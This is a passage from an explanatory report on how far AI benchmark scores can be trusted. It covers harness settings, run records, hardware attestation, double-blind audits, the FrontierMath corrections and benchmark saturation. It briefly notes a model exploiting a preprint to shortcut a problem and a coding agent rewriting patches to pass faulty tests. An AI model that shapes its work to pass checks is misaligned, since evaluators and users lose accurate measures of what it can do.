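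Rankings are also least reliable among the leading models, where people most want them. Suppose every score is the sum of a model's general ability and a quirk specific to that model and test, and that the quirks have a standard deviation of 3 points. If abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as they might across a hundred models of all sizes, two tests will correlate at 10² / (10² + 3²) ≈ 0.92. Among the few leading models, where the standard deviation may be only 2 points, the correlation is 2² / (2² + 3²) ≈ 0.31. The two tests would produce similar rankings of the whole field but often put different models first. The results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are level on the index but 17 points apart at Epoch's work, are consistent with this.

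Hardt's defence therefore covers a researcher testing whether a new training method beats the old one on the same data, and a buyer ruling out models that are far behind. It doesn't cover claims that depend on the size of a score, such as the billing team's 60% or a developer's claim that a model is too weak to help with something dangerous. It also doesn't cover comparisons with people. People who labelled both the old and new ImageNet images did about equally well on each, while the models did worse on the new ones, so a model could beat people on the old set and lose to them on the new one. The billing team can use SWE-bench to cut ten candidate models to three. To choose among those three, it should give them the same 30 recent bugs and have its own engineers review the patches without knowing which model wrote them.

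## What the record of a run proves and what it leaves out

When the billing team tests three models on 30 bugs, it can keep every file and check anything that looks odd. For most published scores, it has only a percentage on a company's website. To judge that percentage, the team needs a run record, which is a log or signed statement of which system someone ran on which benchmark, how they ran it, and what the result was. A full record has about ten parts.

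| Part | What it holds | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Name, version and a hash of the model file | The company sells a different model under the same name |
| Benchmark version | Release, subset, and hashes of the items and answer key | People compare scores on different questions |
| Harness | Software version, and the tools and memory it offers | A calculator or a better memory looks like ability |
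| Prompts | The exact text sent, with any worked examples | One model gets more help than another |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness, time limits | One model gets longer to think |
| Attempts | Tries per item, and number of complete runs | The best of many tries looks like a typical one |
| Responses | Everything the model wrote | Nobody can recheck the grading |
| Scores | The result for each item, the total and the formula | Readers misunderstand what 100% means |
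| Time | When the run started and finished | A website or a hosted model has changed since |
| Signature | Cryptographic proof of who issued the record | Somebody edits the record afterwards |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the answer key changes its hash, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the key.

Few published scores come with such a record. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared format and database for evaluation results. In its data, developers named the platform that served their model 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature (which controls how random the responses are) less than 25% of the time. Contributors may leave fields blank, but the blanks show readers what is missing.

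These details can change scores a lot. According to IBM Research, it isn't uncommon for nominally identical evaluations to differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, noticed conflicting MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model and traced them to different harnesses.

The gaps aren't always so large. When Epoch AI re-ran GPQA on eight companies' models, the scores the companies had reported were higher than Epoch's by an average of only 0.7 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, although a check this size could easily miss a 4-point gap on a single model. The harness does fairly little in a multiple-choice test like GPQA, but in a test of agents it determines what the model remembers and which tools it can use.

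### The same model at 70.3% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the aim. *Results*, a table from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. That score came from a harness with a "provider adapter" (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

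ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous version of the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
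| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A record that omits either the harness or the effort leaves the score uncertain by about 45 points. At "high" effort, the score could be 54.8% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. With the standard harness, it could be anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the effort.

OpenAI had already found the cause with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that its official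 scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish scores both with and without those settings.

Publishing both scores seems right, because neither is the model's true score. The standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface. The adapter shows how well a model plays when it can use the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, since the adapter gave the model its own earlier reasoning and no solutions. But it would be a mistake to compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the leaderboard, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

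Even a percentage score needs a definition. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with people, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48%. By that estimate, a score of 100% is far above average human performance.

### Runs that nobody reports

A record of one run doesn't show how many other runs there were. Singh and colleagues found that one laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and then published the best (cited in Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

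Suppose a company runs 27 equally good versions on the 200-question arithmetic test, and each has a true success rate of 80%. The standard error is 2.8 points. The best of 27 results will be about two standard errors too high on average, so the company can expect to announce a score of nearly 86%. Its record of that run would be genuine, but a reader would need the other 26 records to see that the extra 6 points were luck.

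Averaging over several runs helps, and Google (2026) reported the average of five runs for Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-bench Pro. But it used an internal version of its own harness, so an outsider would need more than the published description to repeat the test.

### How trusted hardware produces an attestation

A company could also write a complete record of a run that never happened. The owner of an ordinary log can edit it, and a company's signature shows only that the company vouches for the log. Attestation avoids this problem by using a signing key inside the processor, where the company can't reach it.

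Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this when a company won't reveal its model and an auditor won't reveal the test. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory. Even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. The procedure goes like this:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The hardware calculates hashes of the software as it loads, and these measurements identify what is running.
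2. The enclave creates a new public key and a matching secret key. The hardware signs the measurements and the public key, using another secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. The company and the auditor each check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. They also compare the measurements with those of the software they agreed to use. If anything doesn't match, they send nothing.
4. The company encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and grading code, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
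5. The enclave decrypts the files, calculates their hashes and runs the test in a sandbox. This isolated area stops the model or the grading code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
6. The grading code produces a single overall result. The hardware signs it together with the hashes of the model, questions and grading code, and the enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.

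A customer can later use a model inside another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. This would catch a company that tests its best model and sells a cheaper one.

In their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: a summarisation test, MMLU, and ToxicChat, which they used to see how often the model produced toxic text. Their enclave couldn't use a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models, so they also tested the compressed model on an ordinary processor without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

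| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. Most of that increase came from replacing the GPU with an ordinary processor, which multiplied the cost by 21.7, the paper's headline figure. Adding the enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2.

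GPUs with enclave features have since greatly reduced this overhead. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) put the usual slowdown at about 5% to 7%. It rose to between 33% and 38% when auditors also recorded the internal activity of a model with about 744 billion parameters. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services and so benefits from low figures, but even a slowdown of a third is far less than a factor of 48.

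Attestation still requires people to trust the hardware's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's secret keys leak, anyone who has them can forge a signature. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. But this makes the model and the questions more likely to leak, because breaking any one of the enclaves can expose them.

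What the hardware signs also matters. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard signed receipt for a single response from a model. The proposal is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards and hasn't adopted it. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, but Tsyrulnikov warns that these don't prove the model gave that response to that request. Proving that requires separately checking the software that loaded the model and produced the receipt.

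Each receipt also has a sequence number, but the numbering starts again whenever the software restarts, so it couldn't reveal the 26 runs that the company threw away. An auditor could require the company to register every planned run in a public log before starting it.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For a benchmark, a company would publish a hash h of its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. It would then run the test and prove a statement like this: "There are weights w with hash h, and a model with these weights gives responses y₁ to y₂₀₀ to questions x₁ to x₂₀₀, of which 170 match the answer key." Anyone could check the proof without seeing w.

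This removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but building the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system, by South and colleagues, as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. For now, enclaves are more practical for large models.

### The double-blind pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested it on its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the runs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind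 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google couldn't see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, both of them public.

The procedure resembles the one in *Attestable Audits*, but adds a step for secret code. Each side may black out parts of its program if the software can show that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides must then approve the code before it runs.

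Google couldn't fully meet this condition. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so nobody could inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge means people have to trust Google more.

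An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. In this test, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so it had more reason than most providers to want the prompts. There is no sign that Google tried to get them, but running the same test on another company's cloud would protect them better.

The pilot's paper gives no scores, so it is evidence about the procedure but not about how safe Gemini is. AVERI's staff judged the MLCommons outputs themselves, and an attestation of how the model produced those outputs wouldn't cover their judgements. The paper also mentions version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and version 1.4 of its hazard criteria in another, without explaining how they relate, which a full run record would clarify.

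### From a score to an ability

Suppose all these problems disappear and nobody doubts the hardware. The record then proves one statement:

*System M, run on items D under settings S, received score x.*

The company wants to conclude that M can do long division, but the statement contains nothing about long division. It identifies D by a hash, and any file has a hash, whether or not it contains good questions. To reach its conclusion, the company needs another premise, such as "a system that scores x on D under S can usually do long division". That premise is a claim about validity, and signing the record more securely doesn't support it.

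The record of a run can be genuine even when the answer key is faulty. Suppose the company's long-division slice has 200 items and 30 of the stored answers are wrong. A system that divides perfectly will score 170 out of 200, or 85%. The hardware signs the correct hashes and the correct total, so the record contains no error. A second system that can't divide but has memorised the key, mistakes included, would score 100%. Its record would be just as genuine, and anyone who went by the two records would choose it over the system that divides perfectly.

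A leaderboard can be repeatable and fully attested even if its answer key is random and its scores measure nothing. Suppose an engineer turns the slice into a four-option test and picks each "correct" option at random. Every system, however good or bad, will score about 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If 20 companies enter, the winner will probably score about 31%. If the models always give the same answers, a second run will produce the same ranking, and the hashes will prove that nobody changed the key after the test began.

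Real attested runs can have milder versions of the problem. When Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama on MMLU in an enclave, it scored 51.4%, or 57.4% if they left out responses that their program couldn't parse. These figures imply that the program couldn't parse about one response in ten. An attestation can prove that the program returned 51.4%, but not that this is the fairer score.

Compressing the model raises the same issue. The protocol can attest that the company made the small model from the large one, and Schnabl and colleagues say this lets a company convince others that an audit of the small model is a valid approximation of an audit of the large one. But proof of the small model's origin doesn't show how closely it matches the large one. That requires testing both, and on MMLU their scores differed by 7.5 points.

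### What a genuine record is still worth

A defender of run records could fairly reply that people treat a score as evidence of ability, not logical proof, and that evidence is worth more when people know it is genuine. Attestation rules out invented results, swapped models and totals inflated afterwards, which even carefully designed questions cannot do.

This is true, but how much it helps depends on the benchmark. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do long division, and then hears that it scored over 90%. A model that can divide has a 90% chance of doing that well. A model that can't has a 60% chance if the test has leaked, and a 5% chance if the questions are fresh. Without attestation, the buyer also suspects a one-in-five chance that the company would have announced a high score whatever happened. Bayes' rule then gives the buyer's new confidence that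 the model can divide:

| | No attestation | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test | 57.5% | 60% |
| Fresh test | 79.3% | 94.7% |

For the fresh test with attestation, the calculation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) = 94.7%. Without attestation, the two chances become 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24, which gives 0.92 / 1.16 = 79.3%.

Attestation adds 15 points of confidence when the test is good but only 2.5 when it has leaked, so people who build attestation systems have good reason to care about validity. A buyer with an unattested score on a leaked test would gain far more from fresh questions than from attestation.

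Records can also help with validity if they include the items and responses. With responses from several strong models, an outsider could find the slice's 30 wrong answers much as Yue and Vance found MMLU's. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends publishing the test conditions as well, and its repository stores each original question separately from the text the model received. This helps an outsider tell a badly written question from one the harness garbled.

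### Sealed questions

The most secure records tend to leave out the items and responses. The *Attestable Audits* protocol returns one overall result with hashes of the questions and grading code. If the 200-item slice went through it, the public would see "85%" and the hashes, but couldn't discover that 30 answers were wrong.

This conflict is even sharper in the double-blind pilot. Its MLCommons prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, which is about as good as protection against contamination gets. But it also meant that nobody could use model responses to spot faulty prompts before the test. Public benchmarks have the reverse problem, since thousands of people can find their mistakes but any developer can train on them. Audits often find errors in well-known benchmarks, so it would be unwise to assume that a sealed one is free of them.

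One compromise is for the owner of the slice to publish a random 40 of its 200 items after the run. The sample would contain six wrong answers on average, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in a thousand. Outsiders could then estimate the error rate at 15%, give or take about 10 points, while the other 160 items stayed secret.

Someone other than the owner has to choose the 40 items, because the owner could pick ones it knows are sound. The record also needs a separate hash for each item, because a single hash for the whole file can't confirm the 40 items without the other 160. A computer could quickly recover a short question like "What is 84 ÷ 7?" by hashing guesses until one matched, so the owner should add a long random string to each item before hashing it and reveal the string along with the item. Publishing the 40 items exposes them to contamination, so the owner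 has to write replacements before the next test.

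## Correcting, replacing and retiring a benchmark

If the owner of the long-division slice publishes 40 items and writes 40 new ones, next year's scores will come from a slightly different test. But even an unchanged test can stop supporting the claims people base on it. Newer models may have trained on the questions, or may find shortcuts that the author didn't foresee. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a model that appeared to find a 2011 preprint and use it to skip much of the intended work on one problem. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Errors can also take years to find. A correction published two years earlier did not fix some of the wrong MMLU answer keys that EconoTimes reported in December 2026.

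People may also start using the score for a new purpose. The billing team set its 60% target for patches that an engineer would review. If a manager later wants the model to apply patches without review, up to four bugs in ten could get a bad patch.

### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 consists of research problems. Epoch AI once had a random subsample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

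A much worse figure came from an AI-assisted review in 2026. In a notice dated May 11 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the organisation reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right, but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. It published version 2 on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

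| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Left in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, so roughly 30 of the 147 faulty problems were found after the May notice, or more if some of the problems flagged early were not faulty.

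If the earlier subsample was typical and its reviewers were looking for the same kinds of error, they missed about seven of every eight faulty problems. That is plausible, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who only reads the solution can easily overlook a small slip. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary on the correction, mentions lost minus signs, counts off by one, and right answers copied wrongly into the checking code. The 42% figure may still be too low, because an AI-assisted review is unlikely to flag a problem if the AI makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

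Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on unofficial leaderboards, gives Tier 4 scores before and after the correction for two systems:

| | Original | Version 2 |
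|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |

Some of GPT-5.5's 37-point rise probably came from luck or from differences between the runs, because the correction alone doesn't quite account for all of it. Epoch scores models on the private problems, of which Tier 4 had 48 before the correction and 41 afterwards. GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of the original 48. Even if all 17 were sound and it also got credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%, compared with the reported 72.5%.

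The order of the two systems didn't change, but Google's lead shrank from 12.5 points to about 3, or roughly one problem. Google's original run also had no limit on computing power, while the other models' runs did. A claim of "similar rankings" can therefore be true even when most of the evidence that one system is better than another has disappeared.

### Rescoring old responses and repeating runs

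The record of GPT-5.5's original run still accurately shows that 17 of the model's answers matched the stored ones. In May, a reader could have taken this as evidence that GPT-5.5 failed nearly two thirds of a set of research-level problems, but by mid-June the record no longer supported that conclusion.

The meaning of Epoch AI's tally of solved problems changed in the same way. After the GPT-5.4 runs, Epoch counted 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 42%, as solved by at least one model. The other 28 seemed still too hard for AI. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were among those 28, models had solved 20 of the 29 sound ones, or 69%.

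Correcting the 30 wrong answers in the key for the long-division slice would reverse the ranking. The system that divides perfectly would rise from 85% to 100%, and the one that memorised the key, including its mistakes, would fall from 100% to 85%. If the owner had kept the responses, it could rescore both systems without running them again, because the questions would be the same.

Other changes do require new runs:

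| What changed | What to do with an old run |
|---|---|
| A stored answer, but not the question | Rescore the saved responses |
| A grader that rejected "1,204" for "1204" | Rescore, if the record holds the full response and not just the mark |
| An item removed | Drop it from the old total |
| The wording of a question | Run that item again |
| New items | Run those items |
| Tools, time limits or other harness settings | Run the whole benchmark again |

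Rescoring also fails when the system could see its test results as it worked. If a faulty test rejected a coding agent's correct patch, the agent may have rewritten the patch to pass, and the corrected test may reject the rewritten version. The agent would have behaved differently with the corrected test, so only a new run is fair.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone who reruns a benchmark after correcting a few items therefore has to use the old harness, or the effect of the correction will be mixed up with that of the new harness. Epoch AI says it plans to tie each of its runs to an exact version of the code, which would make this much easier.

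Sometimes the old model can't be retested because the company no longer offers it. The maintainer can then compare old and new models on the items that never changed. FrontierMath has 203 of those, which is enough for most comparisons. However, a score on those 203 may differ from a score on either full version, because the faulty problems may have been harder or easier than the rest.

### When the leading models score alike

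Even a benchmark without errors can become saturated, meaning that leading systems score too close together for it to tell them apart. The largest study of saturation is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports from major developers, then added widely cited ones and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. After they dropped any that included images or lacked recent scores, 60 text benchmarks remained.

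Their measure compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a benchmark with n items, they calculate

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ), R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−R²).

The saturation score is 1 if the top five models tie and close to 0 if they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a score of 0.7 or more high saturation. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The trend with age wasn't statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers considered all the factors together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

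The index's formula uses √n where the usual standard error uses n. The researchers chose this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With the usual formula, the gap is 4.5 standard errors, so the benchmark easily separates the two models.

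When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual n, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on a judgement about which n to use. The finding that bigger tests saturate less also results partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger n lowers the index even when the scores are identical.

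The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. Five models that all score 20% would get an index of 1, although they have plenty of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and use "saturation" only when models are also near the highest score the benchmark allows, but they admit the two are hard to tell apart. Faulty items make this harder. If nobody could pass the 147 faulty FrontierMath problems, the highest possible score on the original version was 58%, and models stuck just below that would have looked as if they had reached the limit of their ability.

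### Private tests and contamination

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise maintainers not to rely on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also took only one snapshot of each leaderboard, so it measured how many benchmarks were saturated but not how quickly they became saturated.

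Even if a larger study found the same thing, it wouldn't show that contamination is harmless or that private tests fail to prevent it, because saturation and contamination are different problems. Suppose five models can each solve 80% of a certain kind of problem. On a private test of 1,000 items, they all score about 80%, and the saturation index is close to 1. On a public test, one model has memorised half the answers and scores 90%. The index falls to about 0.28, which makes the public test look more useful, even though the only difference it has detected between the models is memorisation.

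A private test can saturate simply because models have learned to do the task. Its scores are then still correct but no longer separate the leading models. That is a good reason to write harder questions, but it doesn't mean the old ones should have been published. The study does undermine the hope that keeping a test private is enough to make it last for years, because developers can still practise on similar questions and models improve anyway.

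### A procedure for maintainers

The owner of the long-division slice could handle all this with a few rules, preferably written before the first score comes out.

1. **Number every version.** Even one corrected answer should produce a new version number, and every published score should carry it. The old version should stay available, as the original FrontierMath has.
2. **Keep a public error log.** Each entry should give the item's identifier, the fault, the fix and the date, and say whether the question changed or only the answer. Epoch's changelog gives totals for corrections and removals but doesn't make that distinction, so someone with old FrontierMath responses can't tell from it which ones to rescore. For a private item, the log can describe the fault without revealing the question.
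3. **Rescore old runs and publish both scores.** The maintainer should repeat the items whose questions changed and mark any model that is no longer available.
4. **State when the benchmark will retire.** For the slice, the owner might stop using it to compare leading models once the top five are within the margin of error at two checks in a row, or once more than a tenth of the items have leaked.
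5. **Test the replacement against the original.** This means checking that it covers the same topics and running the same models on both.

Outsiders will find some of the errors if they can see some of the problems. One reader noticed that a formula in FrontierMath's first public example made no sense, and the problem's author confirmed it in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

A company can retire a benchmark for some uses and keep it for others. Once all the leading models score 98% on the slice, it can't show which of them divides best, but the company can still use it to check whether a new model has got worse at division. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation of a valid benchmark is good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task.

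The comparison between the old and new tests should include older and weaker models. If the old test is saturated, its ranking of the top models is mostly luck, so the new test could rank them differently even if both measure the same thing. Models that score between 30% and 80% on the old test are much more informative. Evaluators should also audit the replacement before recommending it. An audit would have spared OpenAI from having to retract its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post, objected to that recommendation the day after OpenAI made it.

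A successor with a similar name may measure something quite different. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). FrontierMath Tier 4 asks for answers that the problem writers already know, so Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-6 Astra's 3% here are scores on different tasks and don't belong on the same trend line.

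It is also easy to track how the Erdős problems go out of date. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 that mathematicians or AI systems have solved since the launch, and compares the solution dates with the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. As of October 29, no model Epoch had tested had a published cutoff later than the date of any solution. Once one does, Epoch can limit comparisons to problems whose solutions none of the compared models could have seen.

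### Accuracy against comparability

Every correction makes a benchmark's new scores harder to compare with its old ones, and there is often no simple way to convert them. On Tier 4, the reported scores rose after the correction by 27.6 points for Google's system and 37.1 for GPT-5.5. Adding the average, about 32 points, to every older score would be wrong for both, and far too much for a model that had scored 2% because it couldn't solve the problems. A chart that switched versions in June 2026 without a note would show a large jump in math scores within a few weeks, much of it due to repaired questions.

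Epoch was clearly right to correct FrontierMath, because 42% of the problems had errors. The old scores were easy to compare with one another, but they greatly understated what strong models could do. The case for correcting a benchmark is weaker when errors are rare. Yue and Vance confirmed wrong answer keys for about 1% of the MMLU questions they rechecked, or 2% including those that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. Errors that rare matter when comparing models that score 96% and 97%, but hardly at all when the scores are 60% and 80%. The maintainer of a benchmark with so few errors could log them as they are reported and release the corrections together once a year, so that users have fewer versions to track.

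Long-run trends can still hold after a benchmark is corrected. According to Digital Applied, the models Epoch tested when FrontierMath launched in November 2024 all solved less than 2% of it. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the models got credit for none of those, they solved at most about 3.4% of the sound ones (2 / 0.58). The rise from there to nearly 90% is real progress on either version. The correction matters far more for recent models, because a wrong answer key lowers a model's score only on problems the model can solve.

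## Who vouches for benchmarks, and what certification would require

Epoch AI found FrontierMath's errors, corrected them and published the new scores itself. A company that relies on a benchmark may want someone other than the benchmark's owner to vouch for it. Many organisations offer assurances about AI tests, but these cover different things and people easily confuse them.

### Four kinds of assurance

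If a company advertised its long-division model as "certified", the word could apply to the model, the laboratory that tested it, the test run or the test itself.

| Assurance | What it would mean for long division | Who gives it today |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system meets stated requirements | This model may draft invoices | Regulators in a few fields, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices that use AI |
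| A laboratory is competent | This laboratory runs tests properly and keeps good records | Accreditation programmes such as NIST's NVLAP, which covers many kinds of laboratory |
| A run took place | This model got 170 of these 200 items right | Evaluators that use attestation, as in the double-blind pilot |
| A test suits a use | A model that scores 90% on these items can do the divisions on customers' invoices | None of the AI bodies described below |

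An accredited laboratory could follow every procedure correctly and still use a benchmark slice with 30 wrong answers in its key. A regulator that approved a model because of its score on that slice would be relying on bad evidence. Certifying a system therefore also requires a test that suits its intended use.

Companies can also get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops benchmarks, points out that this standard covers procedures and governance but doesn't specify measurements for judging whether a given model is acceptable. A certified company could therefore still sell a model that performs poorly.

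None of the better-known programmes certifies that benchmarks suit particular uses. Each covers something else. A private firm may already offer such certification, perhaps under another name.

### Authors, peer reviewers and scorecards

A benchmark's authors are the first to vouch for it. Peer review adds the opinion of a few experts who read the paper, usually before anyone knows how people will use the scores. All the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came from leading conferences, yet nearly half of the papers offered no evidence of construct validity. Acceptance at a conference therefore doesn't show that the reviewers found a benchmark valid. It also applies only to the version they read. MMLU passed peer review with errors in its answer key.

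Outsiders can also score benchmarks against a list of good practices. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria from the research literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. They scored 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion. At least two of them reviewed each benchmark separately, then agreed on a score. The team considered an average of 10 points reasonably good.

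The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether outsiders can get the code and data to repeat the results. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy script for reproducing their published results, and another four had one for only some of the results. MMLU came last with 5.5, while GPQA got 11.0. AI companies were reporting results on both without mentioning the difference, and the UK government's testing software, Inspect, included both.

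This kind of scorecard is good at finding benchmarks that nobody can check, but it is much weaker evidence that a benchmark works. Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity because judging it would take in-depth analysis by specialists in each subject, and they warn that a good score isn't enough to show that a benchmark suits a particular use. A long-division test with a random answer key could get full marks for implementation and maintenance if it had tidy code, a working script and someone to answer emails. The criteria also have equal weight, so giving a contact address counts as much as defining the ability being tested.

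### AI companies and outside evaluators

When an AI company announces a score, it vouches for its own run under its own settings. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used all 500 from Claude 4 onwards. If a model solved 80% of the 477, or 382 tasks, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 76.4% to 81%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved, and the gap between leading models is often smaller than that range.

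*The Benchmark Trap* cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A run record with a hash of each model would have shown that the models differed.

Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute have less reason to overstate a model's performance, so their reports are more credible. But they usually vouch only for how the test was run, unless they also examine the benchmark's items. An independent laboratory that ran SWE-bench Pro flawlessly in the spring of 2026, before OpenAI retracted its recommendation, would still have reported scores from a test with many broken tasks. Evaluators may also need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

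### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

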